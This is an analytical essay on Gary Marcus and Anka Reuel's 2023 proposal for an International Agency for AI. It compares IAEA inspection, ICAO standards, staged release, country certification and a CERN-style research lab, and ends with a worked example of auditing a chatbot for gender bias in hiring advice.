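# The 2023 Marcus–Reuel Proposal for an International Agency for AI

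## The April 2023 proposal and its authors

Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI (IAAI) in *The Economist* on 18 April 2023. They wanted a global nonprofit that would help governments and companies agree on rules for artificial intelligence and build the technical tools for checking whether AI systems follow them. Nobody has founded an agency under that name. The closest Marcus and Reuel came was the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI (CATAI), a nonprofit venture they announced with the geographer Karen Bakker in July 2023.

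Marcus and Reuel (2023) made the original proposal in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, a guest column of about a thousand words in the magazine. It has room for a diagnosis, a few examples and two historical precedents.

### The authors

Marcus was by then one of the best-known sceptics in the field. He was professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, according to Aspen Digital's short biography *Gary Marcus*, and had founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. His disagreement with his colleagues began as a technical one. Most modern AI consists of neural networks, programs that learn statistical patterns from examples, and Marcus thought such systems would stay unreliable until researchers combined them with explicit facts and rules. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and the computer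 scientist Ernest Davis had argued that the prevailing methods were not leading to AI that people could trust.

In 2017 Marcus suggested a shared public laboratory for AI modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states jointly fund and run it, and physicists from many countries share machines that no single university could afford. Marcus returned to the comparison in a 2021 podcast interview, the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. CERN probably influenced the research half of the proposal, though the Economist article does not mention it.

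Reuel had entered Stanford's doctoral programme in computer science in autumn 2022 and was a founding member of KIRA, a German think tank on responsible AI. The Carnegie Council's *Anka Reuel*, a biography from the following academic year, describes her as an advocate of closer work between technical AI safety and AI governance, two fields that often proceed separately. The agency she and Marcus proposed would have housed both.

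### Spring 2023

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets it write answers, essays or computer code on request. Nobody enters the model's knowledge by hand, and even its makers cannot easily trace why it gave a particular answer.

Marcus and Reuel open by calling ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer internet application of all time. That description comes from an estimate by the bank UBS, reported in Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. UBS based the estimate on traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *19th February 2023*, put more trust in a press report that cited two people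 with knowledge of the figures, who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Either number was extraordinary for so new a product, and nothing in the proposal depends on which is right.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who numbered more than a thousand within about a week, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems, an auditing and certification system, and public money for safety research. Marcus told Marketplace in *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023)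 that he signed because of misinformation, and that he expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 American election a "train wreck".

The Economist article by Marcus and Reuel, published four weeks after the letter, repeats several of the letter's proposals, especially auditing, but does not call for a pause. It adds a call for governance at the international level, whereas the letter called for regulators without saying that any of them should be global.

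On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to limit its processing of personal data through ChatGPT in Italy, and Italians lost access to the service. Liguori and Foco (2023) summarise the order in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. Marcus and Reuel call this a ban, but it was a temporary order under privacy law, and the authority had set conditions for lifting it six days before their article came out. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, the regulator's statement of 12 April, gave OpenAI until 30 April to explain its data processing to users, introduce an age check, and let people correct or erase false personal information that the chatbot had generated about them. The episode supports the proposal in one respect, because one country had acted alone, which is what Marcus and Reuel complain of. It also weakens the proposal, because a national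 regulator had used ordinary privacy law to demand a remedy for one of the failures they describe.

### The argument

The article first lists several dangers, which are more cybercrime, a flood of misinformation before the 2024 election, the design of new toxins and a long-term risk to humanity that Marcus and Reuel present as other people's speculation. Their argument then starts with the unreliability of current systems, which they describe as black boxes that are hard to interpret and liable to "hallucinate", meaning to produce false statements that sound confident. Their example is a law professor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to sexual harassment, apparently because it had combined unrelated bits of text. After an op-ed tried to correct the claim, Microsoft's Bing Chat made a similar error and cited *USA Today* for it, having got the newspaper's content backwards.

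Marcus and Reuel then turn to deliberate misuse, such as faking a candidate's statements or spreading bad medical advice. They add that OpenAI itself had acknowledged 12 serious concerns about GPT-4 "without providing firm solutions to any of them".

Marcus and Reuel base their case for international action mostly on how fragmented AI regulation is. They write that governments had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year with little global coordination. They also point to differing state laws in America and to Britain's plan to divide oversight among several existing agencies. They see the result as a patchwork full of loopholes that also hurts companies, which would have to build a different model for each jurisdiction.

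Marcus and Reuel give no source for the 37, but the number matches a count in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Researchers there searched the legislative records of 127 countries for laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" and found one passed in 2016 and 37 in 2022. The count includes any law that mentions AI, whether or not it regulates it. Sixteen countries passed the 37 laws, and the United States, Spain and the Philippines account for almost half. One of the Philippine laws set up a commission to review the country's schools and mentions AI in passing. A Kyrgyz law governs a park for creative industries, and an American one provides AI training for government purchasing officials. Of the five laws that Stanford HAI describes in detail, only Spain's sets rules for how AI systems should behave. It requires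 algorithms that inform decisions by public bodies to take account of bias, transparency and accountability, where technically feasible.

The figure therefore strongly suggests that legislators had started to notice AI, but it is only weak evidence that companies faced dozens of conflicting rulebooks. Marcus and Reuel do not mention a better example, the European Union's draft AI Act, which was then in negotiation and was a serious attempt at common rules across 27 countries.

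### The 91% poll

Marcus and Reuel contrast the patchwork with broad agreement on principles, including safety, transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness. They cite a poll, published the day before their article, in which 91% of a representative sample of 13,000 people in 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management.

The poll figure is correct. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues report it in *Preliminary Survey Results* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Polling firms questioned 13,350 adults in January and February 2023, 4,000 of them in the United States and the rest in ten European countries. Respondents read the statement "Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a technology that requires careful management" and could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree, or say they did not know.

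The question is easy to agree with, since few people would say that a powerful technology, or even a dam or a hospital, should be managed carelessly. Dreksler and colleagues concede in a footnote that a question of this kind "invites consent", but argue that it becomes informative when pollsters repeat it in the same words. In the United States, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023, and the share who *totally* agreed rose from 52% to 71%. In Europe, the share who totally agreed rose from 53% in 2017 to 68%, although the earlier question had asked about AI and robots together. Any built-in pull towards "yes" should have been much the same in both years, so the rise probably reflects a real change in public opinion.

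The poll does not show public support for an agency. The pollsters did not ask who should manage AI, whether that should happen nationally or internationally, or what respondents would give up for it. They also surveyed nobody in Asia, Africa or Latin America, though the proposal is for a global body. They concluded that policymakers and others still had to work out what kind of management the public wanted. Marcus and Reuel fairly use the 91% figure to show that almost everyone agrees "something must be done", but they call for an agency in the next sentence, and a hurried reader could easily take the figure as a vote for it.

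### The agency and its precedents

Marcus and Reuel want work to start at once on a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, guided and supported by governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, universities and society at large. Its job would be to find "governance and technical solutions to promote safe, secure and peaceful AI technologies". They add that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said two days earlier that the time for such an agency had come. This seems to overstate his position. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* reports that Pichai said there should eventually be global guidelines.

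They give three examples of what the agency would do:

- **Hiring advice.** An employer can paste a candidate's whole file into ChatGPT and ask for a verdict, with no assurance that the answer is free of bias, so the agency would work out policy for such "off-label" uses and develop tools for auditing them.
- **Misinformation.** The agency would consider how to penalise its large-scale spread, and would build tools to measure how much of it exists, how fast it is growing and how much AI contributes.
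- **AI agents.** Programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, then a few weeks old, let amateurs chain AI systems together so that one directs another towards a goal, and the agency would keep experts on call to give quick guidance on novelties of this sort.

Only the misinformation example comes with an economic argument. Marcus and Reuel write that better detection tools would benefit the public, but that companies may not have enough commercial interest in them, so somebody independent has to support the work. This familiar argument for public funding of research is a good one, but a national science agency could act on it too.

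Marcus and Reuel cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as proof that countries can cooperate on a dangerous technology. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Marcus and Reuel note that 81 countries unanimously approved its statute, and the mission they propose for their own agency repeats the IAEA mission they quote almost word for word. The vote took place in October 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima, and not at the end of the Second World War, as they write. That delay makes the IAEA an awkward model for their proposal, since they think there is little time to waste.

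Marcus and Reuel's other precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which they present as the softer option. ICAO is the United Nations agency that sets common standards for air travel, from pilots' licences to accident investigations. Member states write these standards into their own laws and enforce them, as ICAO has no police. Marcus and Reuel say that members "take counsel", which slightly understates their obligations, because a state that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference.

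Marcus and Reuel do not choose between the two models. They say only that finding the right one will take "time, wisdom and collaboration", and that early choices tend to stick, as the internet's early decisions on privacy and anonymity did.

### The TED talk

Marcus made the same appeal that week at the TED conference, in *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), and later called the Economist piece the talk's companion. According to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, a report from the audience, he spoke after Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and before Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who said superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Brockman had just said that OpenAI feared people would use its models mainly for misinformation and election meddling, but that the most common abuse had turned out to be Viagra spam. Brockman had a stake in the matter, but his account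 directly challenged Marcus's central worry.

The article's last line, which calls a global, neutral nonprofit "an important start", also appears in the talk, as quoted by MediaPost. Marcus went further in the talk than in the article in two respects. He argued at more length for combining neural networks with logic-based systems, an approach he has long advocated. He also proposed that companies release new models in stages, as drug makers do, and make a documented case for a model's safety before releasing it to 100 million people. TwinMind's *The Urgent Risks of Runaway AI*, an automatic summary of the talk, records this proposal, and a second automatic summary agrees. TED's description says Marcus called for an organisation "to regulate the tech", a stronger verb than any the article applies to the agency.

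### What the article leaves out

The article does not include a charter or a list of members. Marcus and Reuel do not say whether states, companies or individuals would join, who would vote, or how votes would count. They also do not specify a headquarters or a budget. Their two precedents, the IAEA and ICAO, do not settle these questions, because both are treaty-based organisations of states, while a nonprofit with "support from governments, big business and society" could take almost any form, from a UN body to a charity.

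Some of this is due to the proposal's length of about a thousand words, and Marcus and Reuel say that designing the agency would be "an enormous job". Marcus seems to have regarded the details as work still to do. About two weeks after his TED talk, he wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he had spent all his time since then gathering collaborators and speaking to leaders in government, business and science, and he asked philanthropists for help. It also stayed unclear for a while whether anyone would have to obey the agency. In slides he later presented to the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, Marcus suggested that a voluntary agency would be a good start, though perhaps not enough in the long run.

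## Oversight: inspection, common rules and staged release

Marcus and Reuel leave open whether their agency should inspect, as the IAEA does, or write standards for others to enforce, as ICAO does. They describe each organisation in about a sentence and leave out most of what makes it work.

### The IAEA

The IAEA's inspection rights come with the statute that 81 countries approved in 1956, as the article says, but only for some nuclear activities. Under Article XII, the IAEA can inspect its own projects, in which it helps a member obtain nuclear material or equipment, and any other arrangement whose parties ask it to. In these cases, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need for their checks, and the host government may send officials along only if they do not get in the way. But membership alone does not oblige a state to accept safeguards, the agency's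 word for its checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, as the IAEA (2021) confirms in *The Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*.

There was no general duty to accept safeguards until the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. As the Arms Control Association explains, Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in all the country's peaceful activities. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) have no such duty, though all five have volunteered facilities for the IAEA to choose from. India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the treaty and accept checks only on particular items, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. By June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states.

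Governments report what nuclear material they have to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and tamper-proof seals. It judges how much missing material would matter using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives this as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

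Checking a government's declarations does not reveal what it left out. In the early 1990s, undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in two states with full safeguards agreements. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By mid-2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

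If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The board tells the country to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can cut off the agency's help and ask for material back, and the members can suspend the country's privileges. Any harsher penalty is up to the Security Council or individual governments.

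The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board noted that earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were back in effect by November 2025. Yet in June 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived American and Israeli attacks, or where it was. The IAEA still had an estimate of what Iran held before the conflict: 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. So even with its inspectors shut out, the agency knew what material it was looking for and about how much there should be.

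The IAEA's history is partly encouraging for Marcus and Reuel's proposal. The agency started with narrow inspection rights and gained broad ones through a separate treaty, the NPT, twelve years after its statute, so an AI agency might also start weak. Marcus's later remark that a voluntary agency would be a good start fits this pattern. The NPT's bargain is harder to copy, because it subjects countries without nuclear weapons to full inspection and largely exempts those that have them. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect every country except those where the leading companies are. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which Reuel co-wrote four months after the Economist article, adds that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others, and argues that they have less common ground over AI.

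### ICAO

ICAO has 193 member states and says that each has a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" to interpret and apply its standards. A passenger with a complaint about an airline has to take it to a national authority.

ICAO's founding convention dates from 1944, but the organisation launched universal safety audits of its members only in January 1999, after widespread concern about how well governments were overseeing aviation, according to its *USOAP Background and Evolution*. The auditors examine a state's laws, resources and capacities, and leave airlines and airports to the national regulator, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Their most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* defines as a state providing too little oversight, rather than a fault in an aircraft.

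When a state does poorly in an audit, ICAO publishes the results, flags any serious concern that the state does not quickly address, and tries to arrange help. It keeps the results of security audits confidential because they could help an attacker. An AI agency would need a similar rule, since publishing a way to get a chatbot to design a toxin would do more harm than good.

ICAO relies on publicity and help, but other governments act on its findings. According to Trager and colleagues, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards and can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. Governments can also act on their own. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed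 in Sinai. Marcus and Reuel are right to call ICAO the softer model if they mean the organisation itself. The system around it is fairly strict, because a country that neglects its duties can lose access to some of the world's largest aviation markets.

### A chatbot in 50 countries

If a company in California trained a new chatbot and released it in 50 countries on the same day, the two models would handle the release very differently.

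| | An agency like the IAEA | An agency like ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Governments, through inspection agreements. The American one matters most, because the company and its data centres are there. | All 50 governments, by adopting common standards for chatbots. |
| What they declare | Large data centres, the chips in them, big training runs and the places that hold copies of the model. | Their laws, the powers and staff of their regulators, and any standard they do not follow. |
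| Who checks | International inspectors visit the data centres and test the model. | The American regulator checks the company, and international auditors check the regulator. |
| What follows a breach | The inspectors report to the agency's board, which can go to the Security Council. | The agency publishes the failure, and the other 49 governments decide whether to block the chatbot. |

The common standards in the right-hand column fit the failures that Marcus and Reuel describe much better. A chatbot's slander of a law professor would not go to the Security Council. Common standards would also address their complaint that companies might have to build a different model for each country, and a government in Italy's position could still act alone if it distrusted the American regulator.

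The evidence an inspector would need depends on the rule. To check a rule that nobody may start a very large training run without notice, the inspector needs a count of the chips and records of what they were used for. To check a rule that a chatbot must not explain how to make a toxin, the inspector has to test the chatbot. Some of these tests involve only typing in questions and reading the answers, but Trager and colleagues note that others require access to the model's internal workings and its training environment. Rules about how people use chatbots, such as Marcus and Reuel's example of employers who ask for a verdict on a job candidate, are the most intrusive, because checking them may mean reading users' conversations. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a reply to the Economist article, warns of a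 government that could monitor AI use and punish people for unapproved purposes.

The inspector would also have to repeat its tests, because a company can change its model soon after a test and other people can build products on it that do things the original could not. AutoGPT, one of Marcus and Reuel's examples, was such a product.

### Why nobody can weigh a model

Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over AI inspectors because they track a physical substance. If someone removes 30 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 30 kg short. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

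The other difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspection, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Regulators can measure how much computation went into training a model, and Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring a licence above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion calculations). But programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a threshold that catches dangerous models one year will miss some the next. The plutonium threshold does not shift in this way because it rests on physics. It is just as hard to tell from a model what it will be used for. A system that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both security firms and attackers, and Trager and colleagues concede that no technical test reliably separates the two uses.

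Specialised chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material. They are physical objects that can be in only one place at a time, and few companies can make the best ones. Counting them would show who is able to train a very large model. It would show much less about who is running one, because running a model takes far less computing power, and nothing about whether a chatbot's answers are true. The IAEA's methods therefore suit an agreement to limit the training of very powerful systems better than they suit the problems of hallucination and biased hiring advice, which take up most of the Economist article.

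Most recent work on verification is about agreements of the first kind. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (June 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes an agency that would monitor the supply of computing power and so know where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors would check that chips were not going missing and that nobody was carrying model weights out on a thumb drive, and they would audit the systems that companies train or run there. Brundage adds that nearly every party would have to trust the inspectors to care only about the facts.

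Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, and a separate agreement on secure chips that would do the job of the NPT and build on existing export controls. This is closer to the real nuclear system than Marcus and Reuel's account, because it distinguishes the agency from the treaty.

Two draft treaties show how much remains unsettled. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains numerical thresholds that its drafters describe as guesses needing further study. They also point out that the NPT left the details of inspection to each country and the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a complete example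 text. Its drafters prefer the agreement to a race, though they accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Leaks from inspections are a serious problem, and a worse one for AI than for uranium. An inspector can weigh a uranium canister without learning how to build a reactor, but an AI inspector may need to examine the very weights and training methods that a rival would like to steal. IAEA staff must not disclose industrial secrets, but states are believed to have used the agency to learn them anyway. Trager and colleagues think AI inspectors could borrow from the way the IAEA handles intelligence reports, with non-disclosure agreements, a small number of readers and private briefings for the director general. They expect this to reduce the problem but not solve it,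 and more than that seems unlikely between the United States and China.

### Staged release and safety cases

In his TED talk, Marcus proposed staged release, modelled on drug trials, and a documented safety case. Neither depends on inspectors. A drug company tests a new medicine on a small group of volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, and applies for general sale only if the results are good. For a chatbot this might mean a few hundred testers, then some thousands of users, then everyone. A safety case has to show with evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

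About a week after he testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, Marcus set out a firmer version for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office. In *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, he calls for "something like an FDA preapproval process for widespread deployment" (the FDA is the American drug regulator). He also wants government-backed audits after release, and a national AI agency in every country alongside the international one. The Economist article asks for tools for auditing AI systems but does not give anybody the power to refuse a release.

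The slides do not specify who would grant the approval. If each national agency granted its own, the company in California would have to file 50 applications, which would add paperwork to the patchwork of rules that Marcus and Reuel criticize. If one approval covered all 50 countries, the other 49 would have to trust the agency that gave it, and they would want a body something like ICAO to check that agency's work.

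The comparison with medicine also has an important weakness. A drug trial tests one substance against one condition, with an outcome that doctors can measure, but a chatbot has no fixed list of uses to test. In Marcus and Reuel's hiring example, the maker may never have tested the chatbot for that use. A safety case that covered every possible use would be either endless or too vague to be useful. A regulator could approve a chatbot only for listed uses, but ordinary users would still ask it whatever they liked.

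Staged release still seems to be the most practical of Marcus's ideas. AI companies cannot fully predict what their models will do, so releasing a model to a few thousand people first is an easy way to catch mistakes before they reach everyone. Any government could require it without waiting for others. It does much less for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't limit access once the model is published.

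Requiring approval also has a political drawback, because large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Marcus was aware of this danger, and his slides describe a bleak future in which a few companies shut out all competition with "ill-conceived regulation of their own devising".

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues give the most complete answer to what happens when somebody breaks the rules. Their report has twelve authors, including Reuel and two Microsoft employees, though not Marcus. It covers only civilian AI and proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies.

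1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of governments founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with the regulators and draws on companies for expertise.
3. The IAIO examines each country. It asks whether the standards are in national law and whether the regulator is able to enforce them, and certifies the country if the answer to both is yes.
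4. Certified countries refuse to import or sell products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
5. They can also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. In a stronger version, no country can be certified unless it has put these trade restrictions into its own law.

Step 6 is the cleverest part. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political will, and each government would rather another did it. Here every member's law already imposes the punishment by default, so governments would have to act to prevent it.

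As an example of the standards, the report sketches three kinds of licence, for models above the 10²⁴ threshold, for companies that do a lot of training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Before training, the company in California would send the American regulator its plans, with details of its data and hardware. The regulator would check that the run used the hardware named and would later control the terms of release. The IAIO would check only the regulator. If the United States were certified, the chatbot could go on sale in the other 49 countries. If the company were in an uncertified country, those countries would keep the chatbot out.

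This arrangement keeps trade secrets within each country, so the leading countries should accept it more readily than they would international inspectors. Small countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies. The report cites Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared outside inspection to the certificate in a lift, which would be less convincing if the building's owner had signed it.

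The evidence that such systems work is mixed. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training would explain much of that improvement under any regulator. Their figures for the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and publicly lists the weak ones, are more relevant. The Task Force found 76% of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that governments change their laws when trade and finance depend on it. The compliance figures do not show whether money laundering has fallen, which Trager and colleagues admit is hard to measure.

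I see no easy fix for two weaknesses. First, software does not pass through customs, and a ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would be nearly unenforceable once office workers everywhere use chatbots. The report says only that export controls will have to evolve. Second, the regime would have less leverage over large countries. Exclusion from the certified markets would badly hurt a small country, but to punish the United States or China for staying out, the other countries would have to give up American or Chinese AI. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could bring down the stronger version of their regime.

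The regime is limited to areas where governments already agree on minimum standards, and the report expects them to agree first on threats to public safety. Bias and misinformation, on which governments agree much less, would come later if at all.

### Inspection without a treaty

A nonprofit could do a good deal of this without a treaty. Companies can agree by contract to admit inspectors. Forestry firms do this to get certified under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, because certified wood can fetch a higher price. A chatbot company might do the same if its customers cared about certification, and the nonprofit could withdraw the certificate after a breach. A government can go further and make access for the nonprofit's auditors a condition of a licence, which gives the requirement the force of national law.

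Trager and colleagues make the same point about certifying countries. Their IAIO needs no special treaty powers, because governments would cooperate to keep their market access. One summary in the report describes the IAIO as an independent nonprofit, although the main text also considers a UN body and a public-private partnership.

None of this would get an inspector into a data centre if the government that controls the territory objected. IAEA staff have legal immunities in member countries, under agreements that the agency's statute provides for. Employees of an ordinary nonprofit would normally be private visitors, whom the police could turn away and a company could sue. Inspectors with a treaty behind them can also be refused access, as they have been in Iran, but they can then report a breach of an obligation. A nonprofit without a treaty could report only that its request had been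 refused. Voluntary inspection may be enough for a chatbot whose maker wants to sell it in 50 countries, but it would not be enough for an agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of powerful models, because each would want the other bound to let the inspectors in.

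## Research and rule-making in one body

The agency Marcus and Reuel proposed would both make rules and do research. Regulators can only check what someone has worked out how to measure. Before they can find out whether a chatbot treats men and women alike, for example, researchers have to devise a test for it. Few international bodies combine the two roles. ICAO writes standards for aircraft but does not design them, and CERN does research but has no regulatory role.

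### CERN for AI

The research half goes back to June 2017, when Marcus spoke in Geneva at the AI for Good Global Summit, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. He spent most of the talk on what AI could not yet do and ended with a proposal, recorded in rough form in ITU's live captions. He argued that intelligence has many components, so building it would take psychologists, neural-network researchers, security specialists and others, more than any single laboratory could manage. He wanted AI to be a public good and feared it would end up with "one corporation or eight individuals". In his view, companies were busy selling the latest discoveries, and university labs worked too independently of one another. He pointed to nearby CERN as an alternative. TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) quotes his description of its researchers "tackling problems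 that industry might otherwise neglect".

He did not say what the laboratory should work on. He told the audience that he did not know which problem to take up himself and wished for something like Charity Navigator, the American website that rates charities, to point AI researchers to the most useful problems. According to IP-Watch (2017), Robert Opp of the UN World Food Programme asked who was going to pay for the idea.

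Marcus proposed a mission that summer in a *New York Times* op-ed, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He wanted an international project to teach machines to read. Such a machine would have to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge, and work out what the writer implied. Each of these, he wrote, was a lifetime's work for a university lab. Google and Facebook had the money, but quarterly reports pushed them towards narrow problems such as placing advertisements.

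In the op-ed, medicine was only a distant benefit, but by 2021 it had become the mission. In the Carnegie Council interview, Marcus said he had suggested "language understanding for medicine" as the rallying cry, meaning a system that could read a scientific paper, check whether the experiment had a control group, and combine the result with other studies. He thought such a system would need a large base of knowledge that nobody wanted to build alone. In an autumn 2023 blog post, he recalled the 2017 proposal as being about medical AI and said the same reasoning now applied to AI safety.

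The subject changed twice, but the argument remained that some problems are too large for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company.

Marcus wrote in 2017 that corporate research was unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs, and mentioned OpenAI, with about 50 staff, as tiny beside CERN. As a forecast about machine reading, this was wrong. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Machine reading turned out to be highly profitable, and a current model can determine in seconds whether an experiment had a control group. Marcus would reply that nobody can guarantee the answer is correct, a complaint he made about LLMs in the 2023 post. But his mistake shows the risk of designing a public laboratory around what companies will neglect, which is hard to predict.

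The argument works better for auditing. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that safety may be underfunded because it is a public good. A company keeps the profit from a better chatbot, but everyone shares the benefit of a better test for discrimination in chatbots, and the company's own chatbot may fail that test.

### What CERN has that an AI agency could copy

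CERN's founding convention dates from 1953. Its governing council has up to two delegates from each member state, by custom a government official and a scientist. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. The council appoints the director-general and approves the research programme. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In 1993 CERN also put the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, into the public domain.

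Most of the physicists who use CERN work for universities and national institutes. They travel to Geneva or log in remotely to run experiments that thousands of people build together. Marcus envied this culture. He told the Carnegie Council that a machine like CERN's collider requires "a little bit of me but a lot of us".

Ho and colleagues worry that an international AI safety laboratory would pull researchers away from the companies developing new systems, so they suggest letting people hold posts in both. CERN has worked in much the same way for decades, and this is probably the easiest part of its model to copy.

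CERN's voting rule would be much harder to transfer to an AI agency. Governments have little at stake in whether a particle exists, so a large country can tolerate being outvoted by small ones. The United States and China would not let a majority of small states decide which AI systems to study. Marcus and Reuel also wanted companies and the public to have a say, but neither has a seat under CERN's convention.

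CERN owns its collider, whereas companies own the systems that an AI laboratory most needs to study, and buying chips would not give the laboratory access to them. Ho and colleagues expect negotiations over access to be difficult, because researchers, like inspectors, could leak a company's secrets. But they note that research into how models work inside may not need the latest and most sensitive ones.

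Like a physics laboratory, an AI agency would have to publish its methods, but it would also have to keep some of its test material secret, as examination boards do. A company that knows the exact questions in an audit can train its chatbot to pass, whereas a particle behaves the same after physicists publish their method for finding it.

### The hiring example

A manager who asks ChatGPT to evaluate a job candidate is using it in a way Marcus and Reuel call "off-label", a medical term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose. With older software, an auditor could sometimes look up the decision rule and see whether it used gender, but an LLM contains no such rule, so the auditor has to judge it by its answers.

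Economists have long used invented job applications to test employers for bias. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered American job advertisements with invented CVs and found that those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Auditors could test a chatbot for gender bias in a similar way.

1. The auditors collect 1,000 candidate files for one kind of job, say warehouse manager.
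2. They make two copies of each file, identical except that one describes a man and the other a woman.
3. They give each copy to the chatbot in a separate conversation, ask what a busy manager would ask, and record whether it recommends an interview.
4. They also submit some files twice without any change, because chatbots often answer the same question differently.

Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

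| Chatbot's advice on the two copies | Number of files |
|---|---|
| Interview both | 300 |
| Interview the man only | 100 |
| Interview the woman only | 40 |
| Interview neither | 560 |

The chatbot recommends 400 of the men (40%) and 340 of the women (34%). The most informative files are the 140 on which the two copies got different advice. If gender made no difference, these would split about 70 to 70. They split 100 to 40, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million tries.

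The unchanged files from step 4 show how much of the disagreement is just inconsistency. If the chatbot contradicts itself on 8% of them, it would have contradicted itself on about 80 of the 1,000 pairs anyway, 40 in each direction. That leaves about 60 men who probably got their interview because they were men.

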